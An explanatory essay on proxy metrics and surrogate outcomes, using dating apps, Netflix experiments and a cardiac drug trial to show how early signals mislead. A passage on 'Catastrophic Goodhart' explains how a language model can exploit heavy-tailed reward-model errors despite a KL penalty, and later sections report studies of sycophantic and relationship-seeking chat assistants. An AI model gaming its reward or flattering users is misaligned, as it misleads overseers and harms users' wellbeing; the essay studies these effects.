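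Sensitivity is also an imperfect measure of predictability, because a model that predicts "yes" for every student scores 100%. Joining two answers with "or" makes "yes" more common, which could raise the score even if the model has learned nothing more about the students. Every version trained models within moments, so the experiment can't show whether slower feedback would have prevented the drift, as Guo and colleagues suspect.

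The participants were students with 15 minutes for each task and no stake in the result. Experts might rely more on their own idea of a useful model, and the essay-marking and coeliac cases suggest that some do. But experts may also have a manager who expects a good score.

### When the easier target is the better choice

Choosing a less relevant target is sometimes right. Guo and colleagues give the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors would like a warning 12 hours before it begins, but there may be too few signs that early to predict it reliably. A model that predicts sepsis only three or six hours ahead may be more useful overall.

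Suppose a model can identify 20 of 100 future cases 12 hours ahead, or 60 of them six hours ahead, with the same number of false alarms. The earlier warning is better only if it does more than three times as much good per patient. A team that insisted on 12 hours because it was the most relevant target could easily save fewer lives.

This argument works because a six-hour warning is still a warning of sepsis, and doctors know roughly what it is worth. A model's score on a different outcome says much less about its usefulness. Suppose a dating service has trained three models and has followed enough couples to check how well each model's predictions correlate with lasting relationships:

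| Model trained on | R² for its own target | Correlation with lasting relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Second dates | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Lasting relationships, from a small sample | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The service should use the model of second dates, at least for now. A team that chose by R² would pick replies, the worst of the three. If the team hadn't followed any couples, it could fill in only the R² column.

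The case for an easier target depends on a shortage of data. If the best possible prediction of relationships from a set of records has an R² of 0.03, its correlation with the outcome is √0.03, or about 0.17. No other prediction from the same records can do better, whatever target the model was trained on. With enough couples to learn from, a model trained on relationships would therefore predict them at least as well as one trained on second dates, even though its R² would still be low.

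### Engagement without a profit motive

Platforms often end up pursuing engagement. They could do this even if they cared only about their users, although a common explanation is that engagement makes money. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away.

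In their model, a user looks through a series of items, such as posts or videos. While still interested, the user gets an average value of v from each item and gives up W, the value of doing something else. After each item, there is a probability q that the user's interest continues. Once it ends, the user would like to leave, but each item has a probability p of triggering an impulse to see one more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this quality "moreishness". The expected length of a visit and its expected value to the user are

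Length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted to see, and the second covers the ones seen on impulse, which take time and provide no benefit. If the expected value is negative, the user doesn't visit.

Suppose v is 1.6 and W is 1. The platform can then lengthen visits in two very different ways:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Value to the user |
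|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 2 |
| As moreish as the user will accept | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 4.8 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the last two rows, although one kind of content is worth 4.8 to the user and the other nothing. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the content that maximizes engagement is always worth zero to the user. If the platform increases moreishness any further, the user quits abruptly, which would puzzle a company that had seen engagement rise with every earlier change.

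Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for users. If v is 1.6 + 0.8p instead of 1.6, for example, the user is best off when p is 0.5, with six items per visit and a value of 4. Until p reaches 0.5, a platform that pursues engagement also helps the user. But engagement keeps rising until p is about 0.87, when the user sees 11 or 12 items and again gets nothing from the visit.

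The platform in this model goes wrong because nobody records the value of a visit, so it uses the visit's length as a substitute. This happens even when the platform knows exactly how long each visit will last, and it doesn't require a profit motive. Kleinberg and colleagues note that even an altruistic browser plug-in that reordered a user's feed would have to favour engaging content if it could observe only behaviour. They don't deny that profit matters, and the model doesn't show how often real platforms are in this position.

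*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) describes a different way that engagement can mislead. In its model, a platform shows a user two items at each visit. Popular items are typically worth 1 to everyone. Niche items are typically worth (1 − p)/p to a small share p of users and −1 to everyone else, so their average value is zero. (This p is unrelated to moreishness.) Each item's value varies randomly around its typical level, and the user picks the better item or neither.

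Suppose 1% of users are fans of niche items and value each one at 99. If the platform shows two popular items, users choose one of them in 84% of visits. If it replaces one with a niche item, fans choose something in nearly every visit, but the other 99% of users do so in only 76%. Engagement, the share of visits in which users choose something, therefore drops, but the average value to users rises because the fans gain so much. A platform that maximizes engagement will show only popular items, so it will never find out who the fans are.

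As an alternative, Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one item of each kind and dropping the niche items for people who don't choose them often enough. The resulting loss of engagement depends on how heavily the platform weights future visits, expressed as a discount factor. At 0.99, each visit counts 1% less than the one before it, and at 0 only the current visit counts.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
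|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A patient platform could therefore make its users much better off while losing almost no engagement. These figures apply when fans are extremely rare and value niche items enormously. They also depend on adding up value across people, so that one delighted fan can outweigh many slightly disappointed users. In simulations with smoother distributions of taste, engagement and value still conflicted, but only when few enough people liked the niche items.

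Something similar could happen in dating, since a reply counts as one reply whether the sender is mildly curious or has found a future spouse. A service that maximizes replies would show everyone the most popular members. But the remedy may not work as well in dating. A few visits can reveal whether someone likes niche videos, because there are many such videos, but a person who would suit one particular member may be unlike anyone else. Popular members also have limited time for dates, while any number of people can watch a popular video.

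### What it costs when couples leave

A commenter on an online forum, ofer, argued that dating companies have a financial incentive to train their models to avoid matches that lead two people to leave a service for good, because such matches are "super-negative" for the metrics that the companies probably optimize. The commenter thought the models might be much better than any human at predicting these matches.

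This last step is doubtful, because a service can only hold back a lasting match if it recognises it beforehand, and the evidence suggests that nobody can do that well. The same limit on prediction makes it hard to introduce people to the right partner.

A company can reduce the number of matches without predicting individual ones. It could test two versions of its app and keep the one that earns more over the following months. If better introductions make members cancel sooner, the worse version might earn more, and the company could keep it without anyone there knowing why it did.

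Another commenter replied to ofer that most people eventually leave a dating service, and it is far better for the company if they leave with a partner, because others will then take the service seriously. When asked whether word of mouth matters that much, the commenter admitted knowing little about dating companies but said that other subscription businesses give it great weight and can measure its value.

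The balance depends on numbers that dating companies don't usually publish. Suppose members pay $20 a month, and each half of a couple would otherwise have stayed for another four months. The service loses $160 when they leave together. If a new member brings in $80 on average, the couple has to attract two new members to replace that. But if both would have given up within a month anyway, the loss is only $40, and one new member for every two couples is enough. Members who use a free version cost the company no subscription when they leave. Hinge has a free version, which its chief executive, Justin McLeod, has called "sacred", according to *Hinge's CEO insists the app doesn't have an 'attractiveness score'* (Ventresca, 2024).

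An ordinary experiment would measure these losses but not the gains. If couples from the better version tell their friends about it, the friends who join will be split at random between the two versions, so both get equal credit for the new members. The cancelled subscriptions, however, count only against the better version. The company could therefore reject that version even if helping couples would be more profitable in the long run.

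Companies probably have more reason to care about their reputation now than when growth was easy. Marketplace's *Dating apps are refocusing in hopes of regaining users* (2026) reports that apps such as Hinge and Grindr are trying to win users back with AI matchmakers, live events and premium subscriptions. These changes fit either side of the argument, because events might help members meet someone, while premium subscriptions earn more from members who are still looking.

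### What Hinge asks after a date

Hinge, which advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", has taken at least one step towards measuring what its members want. In October 2018 it launched We Met, which asks members about their dates. According to CNN (2018), McLeod said the answers would help Hinge recommend better matches, and the company also hoped to identify people who behave badly on dates. Elite Daily's *Hinge's Newest Feature Is Designed To Make Your Next First Date* describes a survey of at most two questions. Hinge waits four days before asking because members take four days to meet on average.

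According to Global Dating Insights' *'We Met' Gives Hinge Feedback on Users' First Dates*, McLeod considered a great date the "strongest signal" that the app had come close to a member's type. Hinge says that if someone doesn't want a second date, it will consider this when recommending new people.

A dating service can easily collect some of the missing data by asking members how their dates went, but the answers need careful handling. Engadget (2018) reported Hinge's figures from early tests, in which 90% of members said their first dates were great and 72% wanted a second one. People who had a bad evening may be less likely to open the app and answer. If only 30% of daters replied and half of the others had a great time, the true figure would be 62% rather than 90%.

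The interests of the company and its members are also still easy to reconcile at the first date. Someone who enjoyed a date four days after exchanging numbers may keep the app for weeks, but someone still with the same person a year later has no use for it. The company's description of We Met covers only the date. Hinge likewise presents its 2025 product changes, such as advice on writing more distinctive profile answers, as ways to help people get closer to a date. A date is a better target than a reply, but it doesn't resolve the conflict over lasting relationships.

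### Telling the explanations apart

Replies keep people on the app, leave a record, arrive within hours and are relatively easy to predict. A service could choose to optimize for them for any of these reasons, so the choice alone is no evidence that predictability was the cause. To find out, we would need to change one of these properties and leave the others as they are.

| If the main reason is | The team should move towards relationships when |
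|---|---|
| Profit | The service earns as much from couples who leave as from members who stay |
| Missing data | It receives records of which couples lasted |
| Slow results | It can learn from thousands of past couples without waiting |
| Predictability | Its model of relationships improves, or it no longer sees the scores |

Comparing dating services with different sources of income could help test whether profit explains their choice of target. SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates Oct '26* (2026) reports that Singapore's FirstDate uses an algorithm to match government workers. If its owners earn nothing from keeping members and it still ranks people by their chance of a reply, profit can't be the whole explanation. If it ranks them by something closer to a relationship, that would support the profit explanation but be less conclusive, because a public service may also have better data or be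 able to wait longer for results.

Hinge's We Met feature could provide another test. Since 2018, Hinge has been able to collect users' answers about their dates within days. If those answers still had little influence on its rankings, neither missing data nor slow results would be a good explanation for ignoring first dates, which would leave profit and predictability. Hinge could distinguish between these two by checking whether the answers' influence grew whenever its model of them improved. Public descriptions of We Met don't give the answers' weight in the rankings, and knowing it wouldn't be enough, because even a heavily weighted prediction has little influence if it varies little between candidates.

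Project records would also help if they showed when a team dropped each target and what it knew at the time. The diabetes researcher changed targets after seeing that the first was hard to predict, which suggests that predictability was the reason, while CarCorp's team changed because it lacked data. A company that logged every target it tried, with its score and the reason for rejecting it, could distinguish these reasons in its own work. This would be more reliable than asking people years later, especially as Guo and colleagues' participants believed they had given relevance enough weight.

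The most direct test would be an experiment that gives professional teams the same records of replies and relationships, the same deadline and the same payment, but shows only some of them scores for how well each target can be predicted. If those teams chose replies more often than the others, the scores must have caused the difference. Another group could get its scores a week late, to test whether fast feedback strengthens the shift toward predictable targets. No study has yet done this for engagement. The existing evidence that predictability itself changes people's targets comes from a few data scientists' recollections and from students choosing among survey answers. Missing data and slow results would be enough to explain why a dating service starts with replies.

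## Using early signals in place of a distant outcome

A dating service that can't wait years to learn which couples last could track an earlier event that is more informative than a reply, such as a second date. Second dates happen within weeks, and members can report them. The service could then use second dates as a surrogate for lasting relationships. If a new way of introducing people led to more second dates, the service would infer that it will also lead to more lasting relationships. That inference holds only under conditions that are hard to check without waiting.

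### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes how to estimate a long-term effect from early signals. The method combines two datasets. The past data contain an early signal S and the eventual outcome Y, but no experiment. The experimental data contain the treatment W (1 for the new version, 0 for the old one) and S, but not Y, because the outcome hasn't happened yet.

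The first step is to learn from the past data what outcome follows each value of the signal, on average:

h(s) = E[Y | S = s]

The second step is to calculate h(S) for everyone in the experiment and compare the two groups:

Estimated effect = E[h(S) | W = 1] − E[h(S) | W = 0]

The signal can combine several measurements, and the model can also use facts X that the service recorded before the experiment.

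Suppose a dating service has followed past pairs for two years. Of the pairs that had a second date, 20% are still together, compared with 1% of those that didn't. The service then tests a new way of introducing people, and the share of pairs that have a second date rises from 30% to 36%.

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that have a second date | 30% | 36% |
| Average of h(S) | 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 1% = 6.7% | 0.36 × 20% + 0.64 × 1% = 7.8% |

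By the index's estimate, the new method will raise lasting relationships by 1.1 percentage points. By the usual rule for sample sizes, the service would need about 8,300 pairs in each group and two years to detect a rise that small directly. It can detect the rise in second dates with about 1,000 pairs per group in a few weeks.

### What has to be true

The saving depends on three assumptions. Below, ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and | means "among people with the same".

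- Unconfoundedness: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X. Here Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with the treatment and Y(0) the outcome without it, and likewise for S. Who gets the treatment must be unrelated to how people would fare either way. Random assignment guarantees this.
- Surrogacy: W ⊥ Y | S, X. Once we know someone's early signal and background, knowing whether they received the treatment must tell us nothing more about their outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this condition in 1989, and it is often called Prentice's criterion.
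- Comparability: P ⊥ Y | S, X, where P records which dataset a person belongs to. The same early signal must lead to the same outcomes in the experiment as in the past data, and every value of the signal in the experiment must also occur in the past data.

Athey and colleagues prove that these datasets can't test the assumptions, because neither contains both the treatment and the outcome.

A strong correlation between second dates and lasting relationships doesn't establish surrogacy. Suppose the "new method" is a voucher for a free dinner on the second date. Out of every 100 pairs, six more go on a second date, but only for the dinner, and their chance of lasting stays at 1%. The share that last falls from 20% to 16.8% among pairs that have a second date, and stays at 6.7% among all pairs. The voucher hasn't produced any more lasting relationships, but the index rises by the same 1.1 points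 as before.

If the old method still works as it did in the past data, the error is

True effect − estimated effect = E[m(S) − h(S) | W = 1]

where m(s) is the average outcome among treated pairs with signal s. For the voucher, this is 36% × (16.8% − 20%), or −1.1 points, which cancels the whole estimated gain.

Athey and colleagues show that without some limit on how badly surrogacy fails, and if the outcome has no upper or lower bound, the data are consistent with an effect of any size. With such a limit, they can bound the index's error. If the service somehow knew that a treatment changes the success rate by at most one point among pairs with the same signal, the index could still be wrong by up to one point, which is nearly as large as the effect it estimated.

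Using more signals can help. In one of the paper's examples, a company learns from informative advertisements that people who click are more likely to buy. It then tests a clickbait advertisement, which attracts clicks from people uninterested in the product. An index based on clicks alone would be badly wrong, but adding time spent on the website would probably reduce the error. A dating service could ask both people after the second date whether they wanted to meet again, which a free dinner is less likely to change.

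A hidden common cause can also violate surrogacy. People who are ready to settle down may go on more second dates and also stay in relationships longer. Some of the correlation then comes from that readiness, and persuading other people to go on a second date won't reproduce it. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases with this kind of unobserved confounding, but it requires further assumptions.

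### When the surrogate improves and the outcome gets worse

In the worst case, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate and the surrogate predicts a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Suppose a dating service adds a coaching feature that helps members avoid awkward subjects on a first date. More pairs meet again, but they discover serious disagreements later, and some couples who would have worked through them early break up.

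| | Without coaching | With coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that have a second date | 30% | 40% |
| Share of these that last | 20% | 12% |
| Share of other pairs that last | 1% | 1% |
| Share of all pairs that last | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| Share that the index predicts will last | 6.7% | 8.6% |

In both groups, pairs that have a second date are at least twelve times as likely to last as pairs that don't. The surrogate, a second date, therefore predicts well which pairs will last, but the feature's effect on second dates is the opposite of its effect on whether pairs last.

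A well-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, hoping to prevent deaths. Investigators first gave patients a drug to check that it suppressed their extra beats, then randomly assigned those who responded to continue with a drug or take a placebo.

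Within an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to matching placebos. The investigators attributed 43 of the deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group to abnormal heart rhythms. The drugs had improved the surrogate, but patients assigned to them died at more than twice the rate of those assigned to placebos. No number of records from untreated patients could have revealed this, because the drugs, not the extra beats, caused the harm.

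### How well surrogates have worked

Researchers can find out how often the paradox happens by estimating a long-term effect from early data, waiting, and comparing the estimate with the effect they later measure.

Athey and colleagues used early employment data to estimate the long-term effect of a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, in the late 1980s. Its evaluators had randomly assigned people to the programme or a control group. Records covered the next nine years, over which the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers learned the link between early and later employment from three other Californian sites, then estimated the nine-year effect in Riverside from the first few quarters.

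| Quarters of data | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

Because the programme's effect faded, the average effect measured to date remained well above the long-term effect for years. The index came close to the long-term effect with six quarters of data. With three or fewer quarters, surrogacy failed a direct test, because the programme still predicted later employment among people with the same early records.

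This is encouraging, but the outcome was an average that included the early quarters, which made it easier to predict. The researchers also needed the nine-year data to learn that six quarters were enough. They propose building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies, so that researchers can use them in later evaluations, but no such library exists for relationships.

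Commercial tests have also been fairly favourable. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), estimates from an index of early signals became indistinguishable from the effects on actual 18-month revenue after the first month. Choosing whom to target by their revenue over the first few months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy, so how the researchers combined the early signals mattered.

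In the largest single test, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*) used 200 Netflix experiments that compared 1,098 variants of the company's personalization algorithms with the existing versions. They predicted each member's average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days of the same measure. The prediction led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days of data about 95% of the time.

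That figure should be compared with about 79%, the share of variants that had no significant effect at 63 days, because an index that always reported "no effect" would have been right about those. (The paper's rounded percentages also don't quite fit together. The index found significant effects for only 13.5% of variants, which would limit agreement to 92.5%.) The results for successful variants are more informative. Of the variants that would have been launched based on the index, 79% were also winners at 63 days, and the index identified 65% of all the winners. It never favoured a variant that turned out to be significantly harmful.

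Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the improvements may be worth it because two-week tests could let a company run up to four times as many experiments. It would need about 53% more experiments to find the same number of improvements. But 14 of the 63 days counted towards both the prediction and the outcome, and two months is short compared with the length of a relationship.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-run and long-run effects often differ in size but rarely in sign. At Pinterest, for example, a notification badge raised daily active users by 7% at first and by 2.5% in the long run. Participants also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the early value of the long-term measure itself.

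The exceptions cluster in a few areas. One is pricing, and another is games that charge players so aggressively that they leave. The area most relevant to dating is the quality of what a platform shows people:

- Bing deliberately made its search results worse in an experiment. People searched more to complete the same tasks, then gradually came back less often.
- Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications. Time spent on the service fell at first but was higher than in the control group after a year.
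- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and risen above the comparison group's after three months.

A dating service that made worse introductions might see a pattern like Bing's, with members sending more messages to find one good date.

Sigerson and colleagues warn that systematic public evidence on reversals is scarce. Teams usually stop experiments with very large effects early, so the experiments that run for a long time are not a representative sample. Most of these studies also use continued use or revenue as the long-term outcome. They show that early use is a decent guide to later use, but later use is a poor measure of success in dating.

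Companies can also learn surrogates from past experiments rather than from data on past users, and workshop participants generally preferred this. In data on past users, hidden factors, such as how active someone already is, can affect both the early signal and the long-term outcome. In a 21-month test of advertising on Pandora, a music service, methods based on such data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects and sometimes got the sign wrong.

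Past experiments can make short-term and long-term results seem linked even when no treatment has any effect, because a group that happens to contain more active people will look better on both. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random, then measure the short-term effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other. The chance differences between treatment groups that affect one measurement are then unrelated to those that affect the other. Few companies have enough long experiments to learn a surrogate this way, but Netflix had 123 suitable past tests. According to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), the company used them to compare a new proxy with its old one, and has since calculated the new one for 257 tests.

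### Selecting on a noisy proxy

All these tests ask whether a proxy judges changes correctly. A further problem arises when an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest on it.

Take the mildest case, in which the proxy is an honest but noisy predictor and nobody tries to manipulate it. Measure the proxy and the outcome in standard deviations, and suppose that both follow a bell curve and have a correlation of r. A candidate who scores s on the proxy then has an expected outcome of r × s. The top 1% of candidates score 2.67 on average, so

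Gain in the outcome = 2.67r

The R² of 0.03 for relationships allows a correlation of 0.17 between the proxy and the outcome. At that correlation, choosing the top 1% by proxy score improves the outcome by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Someone who took the proxy at face value would expect nearly six times as much. Choosing the top 1 in 10,000 raises the average proxy score to 3.96 standard deviations above the mean, but raises the gain in the outcome to only 0.69.

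Selection of this kind produces smaller gains than expected, but it doesn't do harm. As long as the relationship between the score and the outcome stays the same, a higher score still means a better expected outcome, and selecting harder still helps a little.

### Features built to move the proxy

The relationship between a proxy and the outcome often changes because people design changes with the proxy in mind. Schultzberg's *When Proxy Metrics Break* gives an example from Spotify, where the goal is often long-term retention, which is slow to measure. When people like a song, they probably intend to hear it again, so likes are a reasonable early sign that they will return. A team that wants more likes can improve its recommendations, but it can also make the like button bigger or animate it. Schultzberg has seen changes raise a proxy by 20% while the long-term measure barely moved.

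Sigerson and colleagues report a similar worry about using engagement on day 7 to predict engagement on day 60. A team could raise the day-7 figure by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but the figure would then no longer be a useful predictor.

A simple model shows how much damage this can do. Suppose each possible feature changes the proxy by v + c, where v is a real improvement and c is a shortcut such as a bigger button. It changes the outcome by v − kc, where k is the harm done by each unit of shortcut. If v and c are independent and follow bell curves with standard deviations σᵥ and σ꜀, choosing the top 1% of features by the proxy changes the outcome by

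2.67 × (σᵥ² − kσ꜀²) / √(σᵥ² + σ꜀²)

Suppose real improvements have a standard deviation of 1, and shortcuts initially have the same. As the team gets better at finding shortcuts, the standard deviation of shortcuts rises to 3.

| Standard deviation of shortcuts | Gain in proxy | Gain in outcome if shortcuts are harmless | Gain in outcome if k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 8.4 | 0.8 | −0.7 |

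The proxy's gains more than double, while the real gains shrink or turn into losses. Only the mix of features on offer has changed, not the features themselves. Past data from the first row would show a healthy correlation between the proxy and the outcome, and a company that relied on that correlation would not notice the problem until long-term results arrived.

### Beyond the range of past data

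A proxy that causes the outcome may still stop working at extreme values. Schultzberg suggests that liking songs might improve retention only up to a point. Someone who already has hundreds of liked songs may gain nothing from liking another, and a library full of songs they don't love could put them off.

Suppose members of a dating service went on between zero and three first dates a month, and each extra date was associated with a better chance of finding a partner. A feature that raises the number of dates to 15 might help, or it might leave people too tired to give anyone a second chance. The comparability assumption fails here because the past data include nobody with 15 dates, so the large benefit predicted by extending the old trend in a straight line may not appear. Strong optimization makes this failure more likely because the highest-scoring options tend to be unlike anything the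 service has tried.

### Rare but enormous errors

How far a high proxy score can be trusted also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, very large errors are so rare that a very high score is still good evidence of value. But when the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common, the highest scores may be due almost entirely to error.

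As a crude example, suppose a service ranks members by predicted replies. Suppose this measures their value as partners perfectly, except that one profile in 1,000 belongs to a scammer whose scripts attract more replies than any other profile gets. Assume scam profiles have no more value than an average profile. Choosing the top 10% gains about 1.7 standard deviations of value, and choosing the top 1% gains about 2.4. Choosing the top 0.1% gains nothing, because all those profiles are scams.

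*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the same problem in language models trained with a reward model. Developers usually penalize the new model for moving away from the original, hoping to stop it from exploiting mistakes in the reward. The penalty depends on KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers.

Whether a KL penalty prevents a model from exploiting reward errors depends on how quickly larger errors become rarer. Suppose the original model gives an answer with a mistaken reward of t with only a tiny probability q, and the new model raises that probability to ε. The average reward rises by about εt, while the KL divergence is only about ε log(ε/q). If q shrinks like 1/t², as it can with heavy tails, the reward grows much faster than the penalty as t increases. For example, if t is one million and q is one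 in a trillion, raising the probability to one in a thousand adds 1,000 to the average reward with a KL divergence of about 0.02. The new model behaves like the old one 99.9% of the time and is no more useful, despite the much higher reward. If q instead shrinks as fast as the tail of a bell curve, the penalty for exploiting extreme errors outweighs the added reward.

Kwa and colleagues prove that with light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty can lead to arbitrarily high real value. With heavy-tailed errors, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". The reward models they measured seemed to have light tails, so their warning concerns future rewards rather than existing ones. They note that heavy-tailed distributions are common in real applications. Reply counts on a dating app could easily be heavy-tailed,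 since a few profiles may attract a large share of all messages.

### Liking a chat assistant now and benefiting later

Chat assistants offer a good test of early signals because users can rate an answer within seconds but may not know for weeks whether it helped. Developers who train on such ratings, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, in effect use them as a surrogate for benefit to the user. Several trials have measured both ratings and benefit.

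In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of a language model whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They made these versions by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity at different strengths. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

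In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference shrank to 4 points, but attachment had grown. People with relationship-seeking versions were on average 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this gap widened over the month. They were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. But a month with these versions had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

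A developer who relied on first-session ratings would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warmer versions, though people still found them more engaging at the end of the trial. The developer would have been more misled about well-being, expecting an advantage where the trial found none. Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the assistant more while liking it less. They estimate that relationship-seeking behaviour adds one such case for every 23 people exposed to it.

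A later trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), had people discuss personal matters every other day for three weeks with an assistant that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them. People consistently rated the affirming assistant as more helpful and more understanding. But by the end, those who had used it were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

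This resembles the surrogate paradox, but the evidence is modest. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. The trial also didn't establish that higher ratings predict greater satisfaction in ordinary use, which a full example would require. It shows that user choice alone might not correct the problem. In a separate study of 500 people who tried all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming assistant.

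People may act on advice without benefiting from it, so whether they follow it is another imperfect surrogate, though it seems closer to real benefit than a rating. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 UK adults to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, or about hobbies in the control group. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. Their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies.

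The most direct way to compare early and late judgments is to ask the same person about the same answer twice. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts users to rate a chatbot conversation, then prompts them again when a related email suggests that they may have acted on it. The second rating came 44 hours later on average. Trust ratings changed in 40 of 71 conversations, falling in 32. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that a chatbot had described, then learned that the policy was no longer in force.

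The study had only eight participants, and most of the conversations were about homework. Of the five ratings, only trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), and that change would not remain significant after correcting for five tests. For now, the method is more useful than the estimate, because it shows that developers can collect delayed judgments without waiting years.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) is a larger but less controlled study. It searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these a thumbs-up more often than usual, but less often than usual when there were signs that they had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages written by the assistant to a partner or romantic interest and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Signs of this kind of regret appeared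 in only 0.018% of conversations, though many people who regret a message presumably never return to mention it. The study also compared different conversations, so it can't show that the assistant's behaviour caused the difference in ratings.

An early signal can overstate a later effect without getting its direction wrong. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), people who set goals with a chatbot at first felt more accountable than those who used a questionnaire, but the difference had largely disappeared two weeks later. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) found that one session with a chatbot that challenged people's beliefs about their breakup reduced their distress a week later, compared with people who only completed assessments. Some participants found the chatbot's directness uncomfortable, while others valued it. Training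 the chatbot on comfort ratings might have removed that directness, although the trial did not test whether directness was what helped.

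## Whether systems make people more predictable

A dating service's predictions can improve because its members come to behave more alike. An optimizer that benefits from accurate predictions could therefore change how people behave, even if nobody intended it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the best-known version of this argument in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that an algorithm rewarded for clicks does best by changing users' preferences until their clicks are easy to predict, rather than by showing them what they already like. He expected this to push people towards extreme views, because extreme users are more predictable. He repeated the claim to a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), citing theory, simulations and common sense.

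The argument has three premises:

- The system can change users, and not just respond to them.
- Its objective rewards the change over time. Making someone more predictable may earn nothing today, so later clicks have to count too.
- Training can find the strategy, even though the effect on each person may be small and there are simpler ways to get clicks.

It also assumes that predictable users click more, which isn't always true. Suppose a feed has room for one story, and a user clicks on half of all political stories and half of all sports stories. The feed gets a click half the time whichever it shows. If the user changes to clicking on 90% of political stories and 10% of sports stories, the feed can get a click 90% of the time by showing politics, even though the user's average click rate across the two topics is still 50%. But a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable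 and gives the feed no clicks. Both users would raise the score of a system scored on accuracy, but only the first would help one scored on clicks.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let θ be a model's parameters, D(θ) the data that result from using the model, and ℓ its error on a case Z. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data it helps to create:

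PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z is drawn from D(θ)

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on that data gives the same model. The optimal and stable models can be different.

To adapt one of the paper's examples, suppose a dating service predicts whether a member will like a hiker's profile or a reader's. Without any influence, half the members choose the hiker 70% of the time and the other half do so 30% of the time. The service highlights the profile it expects a member to choose. For every 10 percentage points by which its forecast differs from 50%, the highlighting moves the member's choices 2 points in the same direction. The table shows the members who prefer the hiker, and the results for the other half mirror theirs.

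| Forecast for the hiker | How often members choose the hiker | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

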